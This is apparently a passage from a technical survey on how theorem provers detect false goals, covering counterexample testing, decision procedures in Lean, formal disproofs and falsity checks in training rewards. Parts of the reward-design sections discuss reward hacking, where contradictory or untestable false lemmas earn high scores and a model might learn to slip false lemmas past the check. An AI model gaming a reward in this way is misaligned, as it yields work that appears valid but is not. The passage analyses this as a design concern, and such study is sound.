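A tester can do much better if its developers know what kind of goal to expect. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) describes a system that checks whether two database queries always return the same rows. Language models often translate a question into a query incorrectly, so SeQLean compares two separate translations. It states their equivalence as a goal in Lean and tries to prove it. An adapted version of Plausible searches for a database on which the two queries return different rows.

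Random sampling would rarely find a counterexample for many of these goals. A query may select a user whose password is `pw123`, and a random string of five lower-case letters and digits matches that about once in 60 million attempts. SeQLean's generator therefore collects the constants in the two queries being compared and uses them for most of the cells in its test databases. It produces many small databases instead of a few large ones, evaluates both queries on each, and shrinks any database on which they differ. Lean's kernel then checks the counterexample.

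Gadgil and colleagues tested the system on two published collections of query pairs. In the first, Literature, 29 of the 64 pairs are not equivalent. The search refuted 8 pairs. A language model also proposed databases for Lean to check, and these refuted another 7. Gadgil and colleagues have not yet compared these 15 refutations with the published labels pair by pair. VeriEQL, an older tool that uses a solver instead of sampling, refuted all 29.

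The second collection, Calcite, has 397 pairs, of which only 4 are not equivalent. The search returned 15 counterexamples, none of them for those 4 pairs, and Gadgil and colleagues discarded all 15. They attribute the error to their generator ignoring constraints on the data, such as the rule that every order must belong to a listed customer. Under that rule, a query that returns all orders is equivalent to one that returns only orders from listed customers, but without it, a database with one order and no customers is a counterexample. VeriEQL made the same kind of error when its developers turned the constraints off, and 1 of the 23 counterexamples it returned was genuine. With the constraints on, it returned 4, all genuine.

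Lean's kernel correctly accepted the 15 counterexamples, because they refute the formal statements it checked. Those statements were wrong because they had lost a hypothesis, much as a goal does after `clear`. The same thing can happen when a prover copies a goal into a separate file to test it. If the copy omits a hypothesis or a definition, the check may refute the copy even though the original goal is provable, and a critic trained on the result will learn from a wrong label.

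### A filter in a prover for seL4

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed report of such a filter in a search. Its prover works on seL4, a small operating system kernel that engineers have proved correct in Isabelle. He and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B, on 181,887 pairs, each consisting of a proof state and the next step in a human proof.

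In each round, the search selects at most five goal states, and the model proposes 128 steps for each. A repair procedure tries to fix the steps that Isabelle rejects, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma name with a similar one. Quickcheck and Nitpick then test the new states, and the search discards those with a counterexample. It also discards duplicates, using Isabelle to check whether two states imply each other. If the search fails, the prover passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls several automatic provers.

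The prover ranks the surviving states without a trained critic. A state's score is essentially the average log-probability that the language model gave to the steps leading to it, so it does not depend on whether the resulting goal is true. For example, a false goal reached by one step with probability 0.9 scores −0.11, while a provable goal reached by one step with probability 0.3 scores −1.20. The search therefore expands the false goal first unless the filter removes it.

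For one theorem about signed overflow, the filter removed most of the search. The theorem states when the sum of two machine words equals the sum of the numbers they represent. Of the 8,445 steps the model proposed, 44.2% (about 3,730) led to duplicate states. Counterexamples refuted 52.3% of the remaining states (about 2,460), which left about 2,250, or 27% of the total. He and colleagues report that the prover found the proof much earlier as a result.

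This theorem was far from typical. The filter found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem overall and 11.1 in the searches where it found any, which implies that it refuted a state in only about 12% of searches. With Mistral-7B, the full system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. But He and colleagues write that counterexample detection "does not directly increase the overall success rate".

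### Why pruning may not add proofs

Most of the wasted effort in these searches had other causes. He and colleagues analysed 241 theorems from their validation set that the prover failed to prove. The model had attempted 7.77 million steps on them, or about 32,000 per theorem, and Isabelle rejected 69.8% of those steps with an error. The most common error, at 60.1%, was a reference to a fact missing from the context. Expanding 11.1 false states once each, with 128 steps per state, would have taken about 1,400 steps, or 4% of the steps in an average failed search. The descendants of those states would add to this only if the search expanded them too.

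Removing a false state also saves nothing if the search would never have expanded it. A state with a low score can stay in the queue until the budget runs out. Measuring the benefit would require running the search with and without the filter and counting the refuted states that the unfiltered search expands.

Even a large saving helps only if the prover can use the extra budget. Of the failed searches on the two test sets, 96% went more than ten steps deep, so most did not get stuck at the start. But if the model never proposes the lemma a proof needs, more time will mostly produce more attempts without it. On theorems the prover can already prove, the filter may shorten the search, but this doesn't change the success rate.

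The filter probably missed many false goals as well. Theorems about seL4 often describe what a program does to the whole state of the kernel, which is difficult to sample or to represent in a small finite model. A goal that neither tool can test stays in the search even if it is false. The checks also take time.

Among the 241 failures, 23 had at least one state with a genuine counterexample. He and colleagues suggest that these theorems lost an assumption when they were extracted from the original seL4 files, and count them as faults of the benchmark. The benchmark would be at fault if the counterexample refuted the theorem itself. A counterexample to a later state is weaker evidence of a fault, because a proof step can turn a true theorem into a false goal. Checking the initial goal for counterexamples would distinguish the two cases.

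A counterexample filter could help more in a search guided by a trained critic that scores false goals higher than true ones. Such a search would expand false states early, so removing each one would save more search effort. The seL4 results cannot confirm this because log-probabilities determined the search order there.

### Conjectures that are useful because they are false

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (Nagashima and Goc, 2026) describes a prover that generates intermediate lemmas without machine learning. In one example, the function rev2 reverses a list, while rev1 reverses a list and puts the result in front of a second list. The theorem is that rev1 with an empty second list gives the same result as rev2. A useful, more general lemma is that rev1 applied to xs and ys gives rev2 of xs, with ys appended to the result.

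The prover generates candidates for such lemmas from 16 templates, such as associativity, and by altering the current goal in six ways. Several of the alterations resemble steps in Lean's tactics that can make a provable goal unprovable. One drops an assumption, another replaces a repeated expression with a new variable, and a third gives different names to occurrences of the same variable. A fourth removes a function, which turns the useful lemma into the claim that rev1 applied to xs and ys gives xs followed by ys. This is false for xs = [1, 2] and an empty ys, because rev1 returns [2, 1].

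The prover tests whether a candidate is useful by assuming it and running Sledgehammer on the original goal. The candidate "False" passes this test for every goal, since False implies everything. Other false candidates can pass for the same reason if Sledgehammer derives a contradiction from them. A test of usefulness alone would therefore favour candidates that cannot be proved. The candidate "True", by contrast, is easy to prove but does not help prove the goal.

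The prover also runs Quickcheck on the candidates, followed by Nitpick if Quickcheck finds nothing, because Nitpick usually takes more computation. It stores the results in a table so that it tests each candidate only once, even if several branches of the search produce it. Candidates that survive may still be false, and the prover accepts a lemma only after proving it. Nagashima and Goc explain the design through worked examples and give no success rates, so how much the filter helps is unknown.

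The same problem arises when a critic scores a `have` step. If the score depended only on how much easier the main goal became, the claim `False` would get the best possible score.

### Testing only some of the goals

Testing every state can be too slow on an ordinary computer. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) presents Isabellm, an Isabelle prover designed to run on a laptop. Isabellm can optionally run Quickcheck and Nitpick at intervals the user can set, mainly on goals with quantifiers or logical connectives such as "and" and "or". If either tool finds a counterexample, the search drops the proposed step.

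Isabellm also uses counterexamples to repair proofs. When part of a proof fails, Isabellm can include the counterexample from Quickcheck or Nitpick in the prompt for the language model that rewrites that part. For the goal n + 2 ≤ 2n, the value n = 1 would suggest that the proof has lost the hypothesis 2 ≤ n, which a low score from a critic would not indicate.

The search ranks states by the number of open goals, which stays the same when `exfalso` makes a goal false. Isabellm can also use a learned model to decide which proposed steps to try first. This model scores steps instead of goal states, and its training label is 1 if Isabelle accepted the step and 0 if not. Wherever the counterexample check does not run, a step that turns a provable goal into a false one gets the label 1, just like a step that advances the proof.

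## Using decision procedures and proofs of the negation

Random testing and model finding look for values that violate a goal, so they miss false goals they cannot evaluate. Methods that reason about all values at once can detect some of these goals. A decision procedure is an algorithm that determines whether any statement of a restricted kind, such as linear inequalities between real numbers, is true or false. A prover can also try to prove that a goal is false, using the same models and tactics it uses for other proofs.

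### When a failed proof refutes a goal

Many decision procedures add the negation of the target to the hypotheses and look for a contradiction. Finding one proves the goal. If none exists, some values satisfy every hypothesis and violate the target, so the goal is false.

A failed run refutes the goal only if the procedure finished, used the whole goal, and is complete, meaning that it finds a contradiction whenever one exists. Many procedures ignore hypotheses they cannot handle, or replace expressions they do not support with new variables, which is called abstraction. Both simplifications lose information, as the tactics `clear` and `generalize` do. A proof of the simplified goal still proves the original, but a counterexample to the simplified goal may not be a counterexample to the original.

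Lean's tactic `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, fails for this reason on a true goal from earlier:

```
x y : ℝ      ⊢ 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2     -- true
-- what linarith works with: p for x * y, q for x ^ 2, r for y ^ 2
p q r : ℝ    ⊢ 2 * p ≤ q + r                 -- false at p = 1, q = r = 0
```

`linarith` treats x², xy and y² as unrelated variables, so it can't rule out x² = 0 and xy = 1, although no real numbers satisfy both. It therefore fails on the true goal 2xy ≤ x² + y² in the same way as on the false goal 2xy ≤ x². If the prover first adds the hypothesis 0 ≤ x² − 2xy + y², which holds because the right side is (x − y)², `linarith` proves the true goal. A prover that treated the failure as a refutation would discard both goals.

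### Four procedures in Lean

The tactic `decide` runs Lean's algorithm for determining whether a statement is true or false, if it finds one. Given 3 < 3, it reports that the statement is false. It can handle variables if they have only finitely many values, so it can refute "every n below 10 with 0 < n satisfies n + 2 ≤ 2n", although it doesn't identify n = 1 as the counterexample. Refuting the goal on a limited range also refutes it for all n, but success on that range doesn't prove it for all n, as the prime formula n² + n + 11 showed. If `decide` finds no algorithm, or the evaluation gets stuck or takes too long, the goal is untested.

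`omega` proves goals about integers and natural numbers that involve addition, comparison, and multiplication or division by fixed numbers. It implements part of an algorithm by William Pugh but leaves out the steps that would make it complete. As a result, it fails on some true goals of exactly the kind it is meant for:

```
x y : ℤ
h₁ : 27 ≤ 11 * x + 13 * y       h₂ : 11 * x + 13 * y ≤ 45
h₃ : -10 ≤ 7 * x - 9 * y        h₄ : 7 * x - 9 * y ≤ 4
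⊢ False
```

The goal is provable because no integers satisfy all four hypotheses. The hypotheses force x and y to be 1 or 2, and each of the four possible pairs violates one of them. For example, x = 1 and y = 2 gives 7 − 18 = −11, which is below −10. But x = y = 3/2 satisfies all four. When `omega` eliminates x from the inequalities, it derives that y is between 1 and 2, which is not a contradiction, so it fails. Its error message lists constraints that a counterexample might satisfy, which can guide a search but don't show that a counterexample exists.

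`linarith` can in principle prove every true goal made up of linear equations and inequalities over the rational or real numbers. It is incomplete on integers. For example, it cannot derive a contradiction from 2x = 1, because x = 1/2 is a rational solution. `omega` can. By default, `linarith` also ignores hypotheses of the form a ≠ b, so it cannot prove 0 < x from 0 ≤ x and x ≠ 0. When it fails, it reports only that it found no contradiction.

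`bv_decide` comes closest to what a prover needs for refuting goals. It works on machine words, which have a fixed number of bits, and passes the goal to a SAT solver. If x and y are 8-bit words, the goal x ≤ x + y is false when x = 255 and y = 1, because the sum overflows to 0. `bv_decide` returns values like these as a counterexample. If it has abstracted part of the goal, it warns that the counterexample may be spurious.

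| Tactic | Complete for | Result on failure |
|---|---|---|
| `decide` | Statements that Lean can evaluate in the available time | "False", without naming values, or a report that the evaluation failed |
| `omega` | Not complete for linear integer arithmetic | Constraints that a counterexample might satisfy |
| `linarith` | Linear equations and inequalities over the rationals and reals | No counterexample |
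| `bv_decide` | Machine words of fixed size, unless the solver runs out of time | Values, with a warning if it abstracted anything |

For critic training, only a "false" from `decide` and a counterexample that `bv_decide` gives without a warning are reliable refutations without further checking. A prover can still use the constraints from `omega` by finding values that satisfy them and checking those values in the original goal.

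### Negating a goal correctly

To prove that a goal is false, a prover first needs the right statement to prove. For a goal with variable x, hypotheses H₁ to Hₖ and target C, the negation says that some x satisfies every hypothesis and violates the target:

```
goal        ∀ x, H₁ x → … → Hₖ x → C x
negation    ∃ x, H₁ x ∧ … ∧ Hₖ x ∧ ¬ C x
```

As with 2 + x = 5, negating only the target and leaving the variable arbitrary is a mistake. Neither "n = 0" nor "n ≠ 0" is provable for an arbitrary natural number n, so a prover will fail at both, and the original goal may then seem hard rather than false.

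The same mistake can also make a provable goal look false. Suppose a case split on a natural number n leaves a branch with the hypothesis n < 0 and the goal "n = 0". The hypothesis is contradictory, so the prover can prove both "n = 0" and "n ≠ 0" from it. If it counted the proof of "n ≠ 0" as a refutation, it would label a provable goal false. The correct negation, "some n satisfies n < 0 and n ≠ 0", has no proof.

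Here is a complete disproof in Lean of a goal that has lost the hypothesis 2 ≤ n:

```
-- goal to refute:   n : ℕ, h : 0 < n   ⊢ n + 2 ≤ 2 * n
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → n + 2 ≤ 2 * n := by
  intro H
  exact absurd (H 1 (by decide)) (by decide)
```

The proof assumes that the statement holds for every n and applies it to n = 1. The first `decide` checks that 0 < 1, and the second checks that 1 + 2 ≤ 2 × 1 is false.

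This disproof puts "not" in front of the whole statement instead of rewriting it as "there exists". The two are equivalent in classical logic. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the form with "not" in front to its Lean agent because it avoids rewriting errors. Every parameter of the theorem must go inside the negation, including those that are easy to overlook. For example, if a theorem is about an arbitrary group, the disproof must be free to choose the group.

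Proving the negation can refute goals that testing with rational numbers cannot, such as 0 < x under the hypothesis x² = 2. A prover can use −√2 and prove that it is a counterexample.

These methods can also handle placeholders, which sampling cannot. For the goals 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2, the negation is "for every m, 5 ≤ m and m ≤ 2 do not both hold", which `omega` proves immediately. If the goals also contain ordinary variables that ?m may depend on, the negation is that for some values of those variables, the hypotheses hold and every choice of m fails.

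### Disproving lemmas in order to repair them

Language models often propose false lemmas. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean prover that can disprove such lemmas and revise its plan in response. It has no trained critic. A prompted language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a blueprint, a graph of lemmas that together imply the theorem. The model then tries to prove each lemma separately, using the Lean compiler and a search tool for Lean's library. If it finds a counterexample, it can submit a proof of the negation instead. After each round, the model revises the blueprint around the lemmas that failed.

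Chung and colleagues ran up to 16 rounds of revision on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition. On 292 of the problems (43%), the prover disproved at least one lemma and never more than four. They count problems rather than lemmas, so the share of all lemmas that were false is unknown. But false lemmas were clearly routine, even for a model that proved most of the theorems.

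One of these lemmas, from a 1971 problem, was that a function f from the natural numbers to the integers must have the form f(n) = nᵏ if it never decreases and satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b). The prover disproved it with the function that is always 0, which meets both conditions but is not a power function, because 1ᵏ = 1 for every k. The multiplication rule implies only that f(1) = f(1)², so f(1) can be 0 or 1. The model added the hypothesis f(1) = 1 to the lemma and adjusted the lemmas around it.

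The other example concerns binary digits. The lemma stated that doubling a number adds a 0 to the end of its list of digits, as it does in ordinary notation. Lean's library lists the last digit first:

```
digits of 5         [1, 0, 1]
digits of 10        [0, 1, 0, 1]
lemma's claim       [1, 0, 1, 0]
```

The disproof at n = 5 led the model to put the 0 at the front. The model made the same correction in a lemma about multiplying by four and dropped the lemmas that depended on the wrong order. A correct version also has to exclude n = 0, because the library represents 0 as an empty list of digits. A repaired lemma can be false for a new reason, so it also needs to be checked.

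Random testing would have shown at once that the digit lemma is false, since it fails at n = 1. The lemma about power functions is much harder to test because its conditions concern infinitely many pairs of numbers and its conclusion is that some exponent k works for every n. A proof covers all of these cases in a few lines.

It is less clear how much the disproofs helped. Solved problems rose from 200 with the first blueprint to 508 after 16 rounds, but the revisions also split hard lemmas into easier ones, and Chung and colleagues do not separate the two effects. Moalla and colleagues gave the same language model a much simpler setup, called h1, in which it edits a single Lean file with no blueprint. It solved 75.6% of the problems at an estimated $0.46 per problem, the same share that Goedel-Architect solved at $0.44. With a larger budget it reached 89.0%. Results at this level therefore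 do not require a blueprint with formally disproved lemmas, although a model working in h1 can also test its own claims as it goes.

Google DeepMind built a similar loop for research problems, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes a proof sketch with gaps and sends the gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message for each one. Proofs go directly into the sketch, and disproofs go into the model's next prompt.

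Their full system also uses prompted language models to compare and rank unfinished sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. On problems the system failed to solve, the top-ranked sketches often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Others relied on lemmas that the system described as known results but that Tsoukalas and colleagues found to be invented. Although these models were not trained as critics, they too gave high ratings to proofs that could not be finished as planned. A disproof can expose an invented lemma if it is false, but it may not help with a lemma that restates an open problem, because that lemma may be true.

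### Disproofs during training

AlphaProof learned to disprove statements during training. Its training set contains about 80 million formal statements, which a language model translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. Many translations are inaccurate, and some are false statements. Hubert and colleagues point out that an inaccurate translation is still useful, because the prover can try to prove or disprove it anyway.

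For each attempt, the system randomly chooses between proving and disproving. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives a disprove rate of 50%. It also lists the weights that the system uses to choose statements:

| Status of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1.0 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0.0 |

"Interesting" presumably means that the prover has solved the statement in some attempts but not yet reliably. A disproved statement gets no further attempts. Without disproofs, false statements would stay undecided and keep using compute, and the amount per attempt would rise. The first attempt gets 250 search simulations, and each failure raises that number by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000. An undecided statement reaches that limit after 27 failures.

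If a system splits its attempts evenly between proving and disproving, it needs about twice as many attempts on average to prove a true statement, because every attempt to disprove it fails. In training, those failed attempts also give the system practice in disproving. This skill was useful at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. A language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

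In this scheme, AlphaProof tries to disprove the statements it starts from, not the goals that come up during a search. Its disproofs therefore remove false problems from the training set without labelling any false goals for the critic.

### Why a falsification step may catch nothing

Trying to prove negations does not always uncover more false claims. Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, built a prover for TLA+, a language that engineers use to specify distributed systems. A prompted language model splits a claim into sub-claims. Automatic solvers check that the sub-claims together imply the original claim, and the prover then applies the same procedure to each sub-claim. Zhou and Tripakis added a step that tried to prove the negation of every sub-claim and rejected the whole split if it proved any of these negations. On their 119 benchmark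 theorems, this step found no invalid sub-claims that the existing checks had missed.

They offer two explanations. The models may rarely propose trivially false sub-claims, or the existing check may already catch those sub-claims because they don't imply the original claim. The second explanation is doubtful. The check catches sub-claims that are too weak or irrelevant, but false ones tend to be too strong and so tend to pass, just as false candidates could pass the usefulness test in Nagashima and Goc's prover.

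Another possibility is that the solvers were too weak to prove the negations. To disprove a claim about all integers, a solver has to find an integer that violates the claim and prove that it does. The three solvers had 5, 10 and 30 seconds per statement. When Zhou and Tripakis gave them the original theorems without help, the solvers proved 44% of the 93 mathematical theorems and none of the 26 about distributed protocols. If they were no better at disproving sub-claims, they could easily have missed false ones.

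This would also help explain the contrast with Goedel-Architect, in which a language model looks for the counterexample and then writes the proof. Goedel-Architect also worked on harder problems and had up to 16 rounds of revision in which it could propose a false lemma, while the TLA+ prover allowed at most four attempts at splitting each claim. The null result is a reason to test a falsification step on claims known to be false before relying on it. If the step refutes few of them, finding no false claims in real searches is only weak evidence that there were none.

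### Suspecting a goal without disproving it

Often a prover can neither prove a goal nor disprove it. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates the code behind web services into Lean, together with theorems about what the code should do. If a language model repeatedly fails to prove a theorem, it tries to prove the negation. A proof of the negation confirms a bug. If both attempts fail, the system treats this as a third outcome, and a person has to look at the theorem. The system verified more than half of the requirements, at an average cost of $2.19 per service function, and detected over 70% of the bugs in faulty systems.

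Other provers use a language model's assessment at this point. In *HILBERT*, by Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), a specialised prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. If they all fail, a general language model assesses whether the subgoal is correct and provable. If the assessment is negative, the system rewrites the proof sketch without requiring a formal disproof. Varambally and colleagues report that the model often identifies missing hypotheses or problems with natural-number subtraction. For example, n − 1 + 1 = n looks obvious but is false at n = 0, where Lean evaluates n − 1 to 0.

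Running the specialised prover first saves money because it is cheaper to run than the model, and the subgoals it proves don't need the model's judgement. But the model then receives only the subgoals that the prover could not prove, so the true ones among them are mostly hard. If the model judges one of these false, the procedure doesn't detect the mistake, and the system abandons a sketch that might have worked. That may be acceptable in a search that can try another sketch, but in a critic's training data the same mistake would label a hard but true goal as false.

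Goedel-Architect records whether a lemma was disproved or only suspected to be false. When its prover runs out of budget, it has to report whether the lemma seems false or just too hard. Suspected and disproved lemmas both get the diagnosis "statement wrong", but the blueprint marks only the disproved ones as negated. The revision step can change or drop either kind. Anyone who uses these records to train a critic should count only the negated lemmas as false.

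For example, a lemma from a 1985 problem states that a polynomial with leading term x⁵ and five different integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover failed to prove it and correctly reported that it was too hard. It also suggested separate lemmas for the possible cases, such as x⁵ + a, which has at most one integer root, and proved all of them in the next round. A verdict of "false" might have led the model to weaken or drop a lemma that needed only one more round.

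Moalla and colleagues set the strictest rule. They tell h1's language model to switch to a disproof only when it has a counterexample that it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation. In the prompt, they explicitly reject the argument "I cannot prove it, so it must be false". After each failed round, they use a second prompt to have the model write a summary for the next round. The summary must present an unconfirmed suspicion as the model's belief, not as a fact. Otherwise, one mistaken remark could keep the model from attempting the proof in any later round.

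A disproof counts only if a separate program, SafeVerify, accepts it. SafeVerify compares the disproof with the original theorem, has Lean's kernel check the proof again, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out `native_decide`, a faster version of `decide` that trusts compiled code. Ordinary `decide` is acceptable because the kernel checks its result.

With these rules, h1 found several errors in a collection of formally stated conjectures. For example, the Poincaré conjecture has been proved, but h1 found a short disproof of the Lean version because it lacked a hypothesis. Like AlphaProof in training, h1 applies its rule to the theorem it starts from. But a prover could apply the same rule to any goal it can copy faithfully into a separate statement.

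### Cost, coverage and certainty

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Certainty of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedure | Usually one short tactic call | Goals of a restricted kind | Certain if the procedure is complete and used the whole goal, otherwise a hint |
| Automatic solvers on the negation (Zhou and Tripakis) | Up to 45 seconds per claim | Claims with a counterexample that the solvers can find and check | Certain |
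| Language model proving the negation (Chung and colleagues) | Up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, with up to four retries | In principle, any goal whose negation is provable | Certain for the formal statement |
| Language model's opinion (Varambally and colleagues) | One model call | Any goal | None |

In practice, coverage is well below what is possible in principle. Even the models that Li and colleagues trained to disprove statements refuted only about half of the validation candidates, though some of the rest were true.

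Whether to try the proof or the disproof first depends on what fraction of the goals are true. Suppose each attempt takes one unit of compute, a proof attempt succeeds on every true goal, and a disproof attempt succeeds on every false one. If 80% of the goals are true, trying the proof first takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units per goal on average, and trying the disproof first takes 1.8. If fewer than 50% are true, trying the disproof first takes less compute. A prover with a misleading critic may therefore benefit from an early disproof attempt on the goals that the critic tends to overrate, even if most of its other goals are true.

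Trying to disprove every goal takes too much time and money in a large search. The TLA+ solvers would need more than 62 hours for 5,000 goals at 45 seconds each. With a language model, four attempts of 65,536 tokens per goal would cost about 7 cents at the price Moalla and colleagues list for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's output, or about $370 for 5,000 goals. By comparison, Goedel-Architect's average cost for an entire problem was $0.44.

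A prover can run the fast decision procedures on every goal they apply to, and try to prove the negation only of goals that the critic rates highly but that several attempts have failed to prove. Many of these goals will be true but hard to prove. The false ones are the goals on which the critic's mistakes waste the most search.

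## Two provers that put a falsity check in the training reward

A falsity check can also act during training, as a gate that sets the reward for a step to zero or below when it refutes a goal the step leaves to prove. Two Lean provers, Goedel-Code-Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5, train with a gate. In both, a model splits a theorem into lemmas, shows that the lemmas imply the theorem, and leaves each lemma as a separate goal. Goedel-Code-Prover tests the lemmas on random values, while Seed-Prover 1.5 asks a language model whether they are valid.

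### A formula for scoring lemmas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prove that programs meet their specifications. For a goal G, the model proposes lemmas L₁ to Lₖ and a proof of G that uses every one of them. The proposal earns this score:

```
S = r × v

v = 1    if Lean accepts the proof of G from the lemmas
         and quickcheck finds no counterexample to any lemma
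v = 0    otherwise

r = max(1 − D / d(G), 0)
D = T × log( exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T) )
```

The size d of a statement is the number of operators in it, both logical ones such as "and" and program operations such as taking the length of a list. D is the size of the largest lemma, smoothed by an amount that the temperature T sets. The factor r therefore measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal, and v is the gate. The score is a formula with no neural network in it, so it is not a learned critic.

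In the paper's example, a program receives a list in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice, and it has to return the number that appears once. The theorem that the program is correct has size 18. One lemma, of size 7, states that filtering the list for the unique number leaves one element. The other, of size 8, states that filtering for any other number leaves two. At a temperature of 1, the score is:

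```
D = log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31
S = 1 − 8.31 / 18 ≈ 0.54
```

With a plain maximum, simplifying the smaller lemma would not raise the score. With the smoothed version, reducing the smaller lemma from 7 to 6 raises the score from 0.538 to 0.549, and reducing the larger from 8 to 7 instead raises it to 0.573.

Li, Yang and colleagues also give an example of a useless lemma, the claim that a list l is empty and has positive length. This is false for every list, but like any contradiction it implies the theorem. If its size is 4, counting "=", "and", ">" and the length function, then r is 1 − 4/18, or 0.78. Lean accepts the proof of the theorem from this lemma, so without quickcheck it would score 0.78 and beat the two true lemmas. With quickcheck it scores 0. The temperature doesn't affect this result, since D for a single lemma is the lemma's size.

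The effect on training is larger than these numbers suggest. The model learns by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to the same problem and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose that four of the eight proposals for this theorem use the two true lemmas and four use the false one:

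| Proposals | Score without quickcheck | Advantage | Score with quickcheck | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with the true lemmas | 0.54 | −1 | 0.54 | +1 |
| Four with the false lemma | 0.78 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

With quickcheck, training pushes the model away from the false lemma instead of toward it. A score of 0 works as a penalty here because other proposals in the group score higher. If all eight score 0, Li, Yang and colleagues drop the group because there is no difference in score to learn from. The model therefore learns nothing from the gate about theorems for which it proposes only false lemmas.

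False lemmas may also have entered the model's training before reinforcement learning, when it learned from 281,000 proposals written by GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. Li, Yang and colleagues kept only proposals whose lemmas implied the theorem and were simpler than it, but they mention no search for counterexamples at this stage.

### What quickcheck rejected

The prover uses the same score when it searches for proofs. According to the project page for *Goedel-Code-Prover*, it generates several proposals in parallel, removes those with a refuted lemma and expands the best of the rest. In these searches, which used 32 runs per task, the prover discarded 46.4% of runs on the Verina benchmark, 31.8% on the Clever benchmark and 32.6% on the AlgoVeri benchmark because at least one lemma failed quickcheck.

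These rates are high, but a run contains many lemmas, and a finished proof for Verina has 17 on average. If each run proposed 17 lemmas, each with an independent 3.6% chance of failing quickcheck, at least one would fail in about 46% of runs. In the runs that survived, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the individual proposals because the proof deriving the goal from the lemmas was wrong.

Quickcheck also refuted 47 of the 427 theorems the prover was supposed to prove. Clever and AlgoVeri supply specifications without programs, so Li, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the programs and then checked them by hand. Of the 238 theorems about these programs, 24 still had a counterexample. The prover proved 62% of the 427, leaving about 115 neither proved nor refuted. Some of these may be false in ways that random testing misses.

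On Verina, the raw score separated the tasks the prover proved from those it did not with a ranking accuracy (AUROC) of 0.903. It is not normalized, so it apparently measures the combined size of the lemmas, and lower is better. The result shows that size predicts success, but not that the score detects falsity. Some of the accuracy may also come from differences between tasks, since short theorems tend to have short lemmas and easy proofs.

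Size is a poor guide to the quality of lemmas outside program verification. Li, Yang and colleagues computed r for 32 theorems that people had split into lemmas. r was positive for 9 of the 14 theorems about program correctness and zero for all the others, including ten from pure mathematics such as Lagrange's theorem. A good set of lemmas for such a theorem would get no reward, but without the gate a small contradictory lemma could get a positive one.

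### False lemmas that quickcheck misses

A lemma passes if quickcheck, a tactic that extends Plausible, finds no counterexample in up to 1,000 random samples. A lemma that fails on one sample in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of passing. A lemma that quickcheck cannot evaluate always passes, even if it is obviously false, and the score treats it the same as one that survived testing. "Every real number is negative" may be such a lemma, because comparisons between real numbers are hard to test. This false lemma implies every theorem and contains about two operators, so it would score 0.89 for a theorem of size 18.

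Later stages of training do not correct the mistake, because the score depends on whether the lemmas imply the theorem and pass quickcheck, not on whether the prover proves them. A false lemma that passes keeps its full reward even if every attempt to prove it fails.

The prover also adds lemmas from its own proposals to its set of training problems. This gives it a growing supply of simpler problems, but a false lemma in the set does more harm than wasting an attempt. Lemmas that together imply a false statement must include at least one false lemma, so a proposal for a false training problem can earn a reward only if it contains another false lemma that quickcheck misses. Training on such a problem would therefore reward the behaviour the gate is meant to discourage.

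Li, Yang and colleagues don't estimate how many false lemmas passed the check. The model can't have relied on them heavily, since a proof with a false lemma is never finished and the prover finished most of its tasks. The model also had little time to learn how to get false lemmas past the check, because reinforcement learning lasted 100 steps, each with 64 problems and eight proposals per problem, or about 51,000 proposals in total. A longer run would give it more chances to learn this.

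### A language model that judges lemmas

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, describe a ByteDance system for competition and graduate-level mathematics. One language model writes a proof in ordinary language. A second, the sketch model, turns it into a Lean sketch, which consists of lemmas without proofs and a proof of the theorem from those lemmas. A third model then tries to prove the lemmas in Lean. The sketch model learns from this reward:

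```
R = +1    if the sketch has at least 3 lemmas,
          Lean accepts its structure, and
          its quality score is at least 0.7
R = -1    otherwise
```

The falsity check is part of the quality score. The natural-language prover examines each lemma, and if it finds any lemma invalid, the quality score is −1 and the sketch fails. If every lemma passes, a language model gives the whole sketch a semantic score, so this score comes from a learned judge rather than a formula like the one in Goedel-Code-Prover. Unlike critics that score a goal in a single pass, this judge reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues expect it to generalize better than a model that only outputs a number.

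The prompt for the lemma check tells the judge to look for a proof or a counterexample. The judge may use definitions from the sketch but must ignore the other lemmas, which might be false themselves. It must also look for missing hypotheses, such as the convergence of an infinite sum, and for Lean's conventions, such as those for natural-number subtraction.

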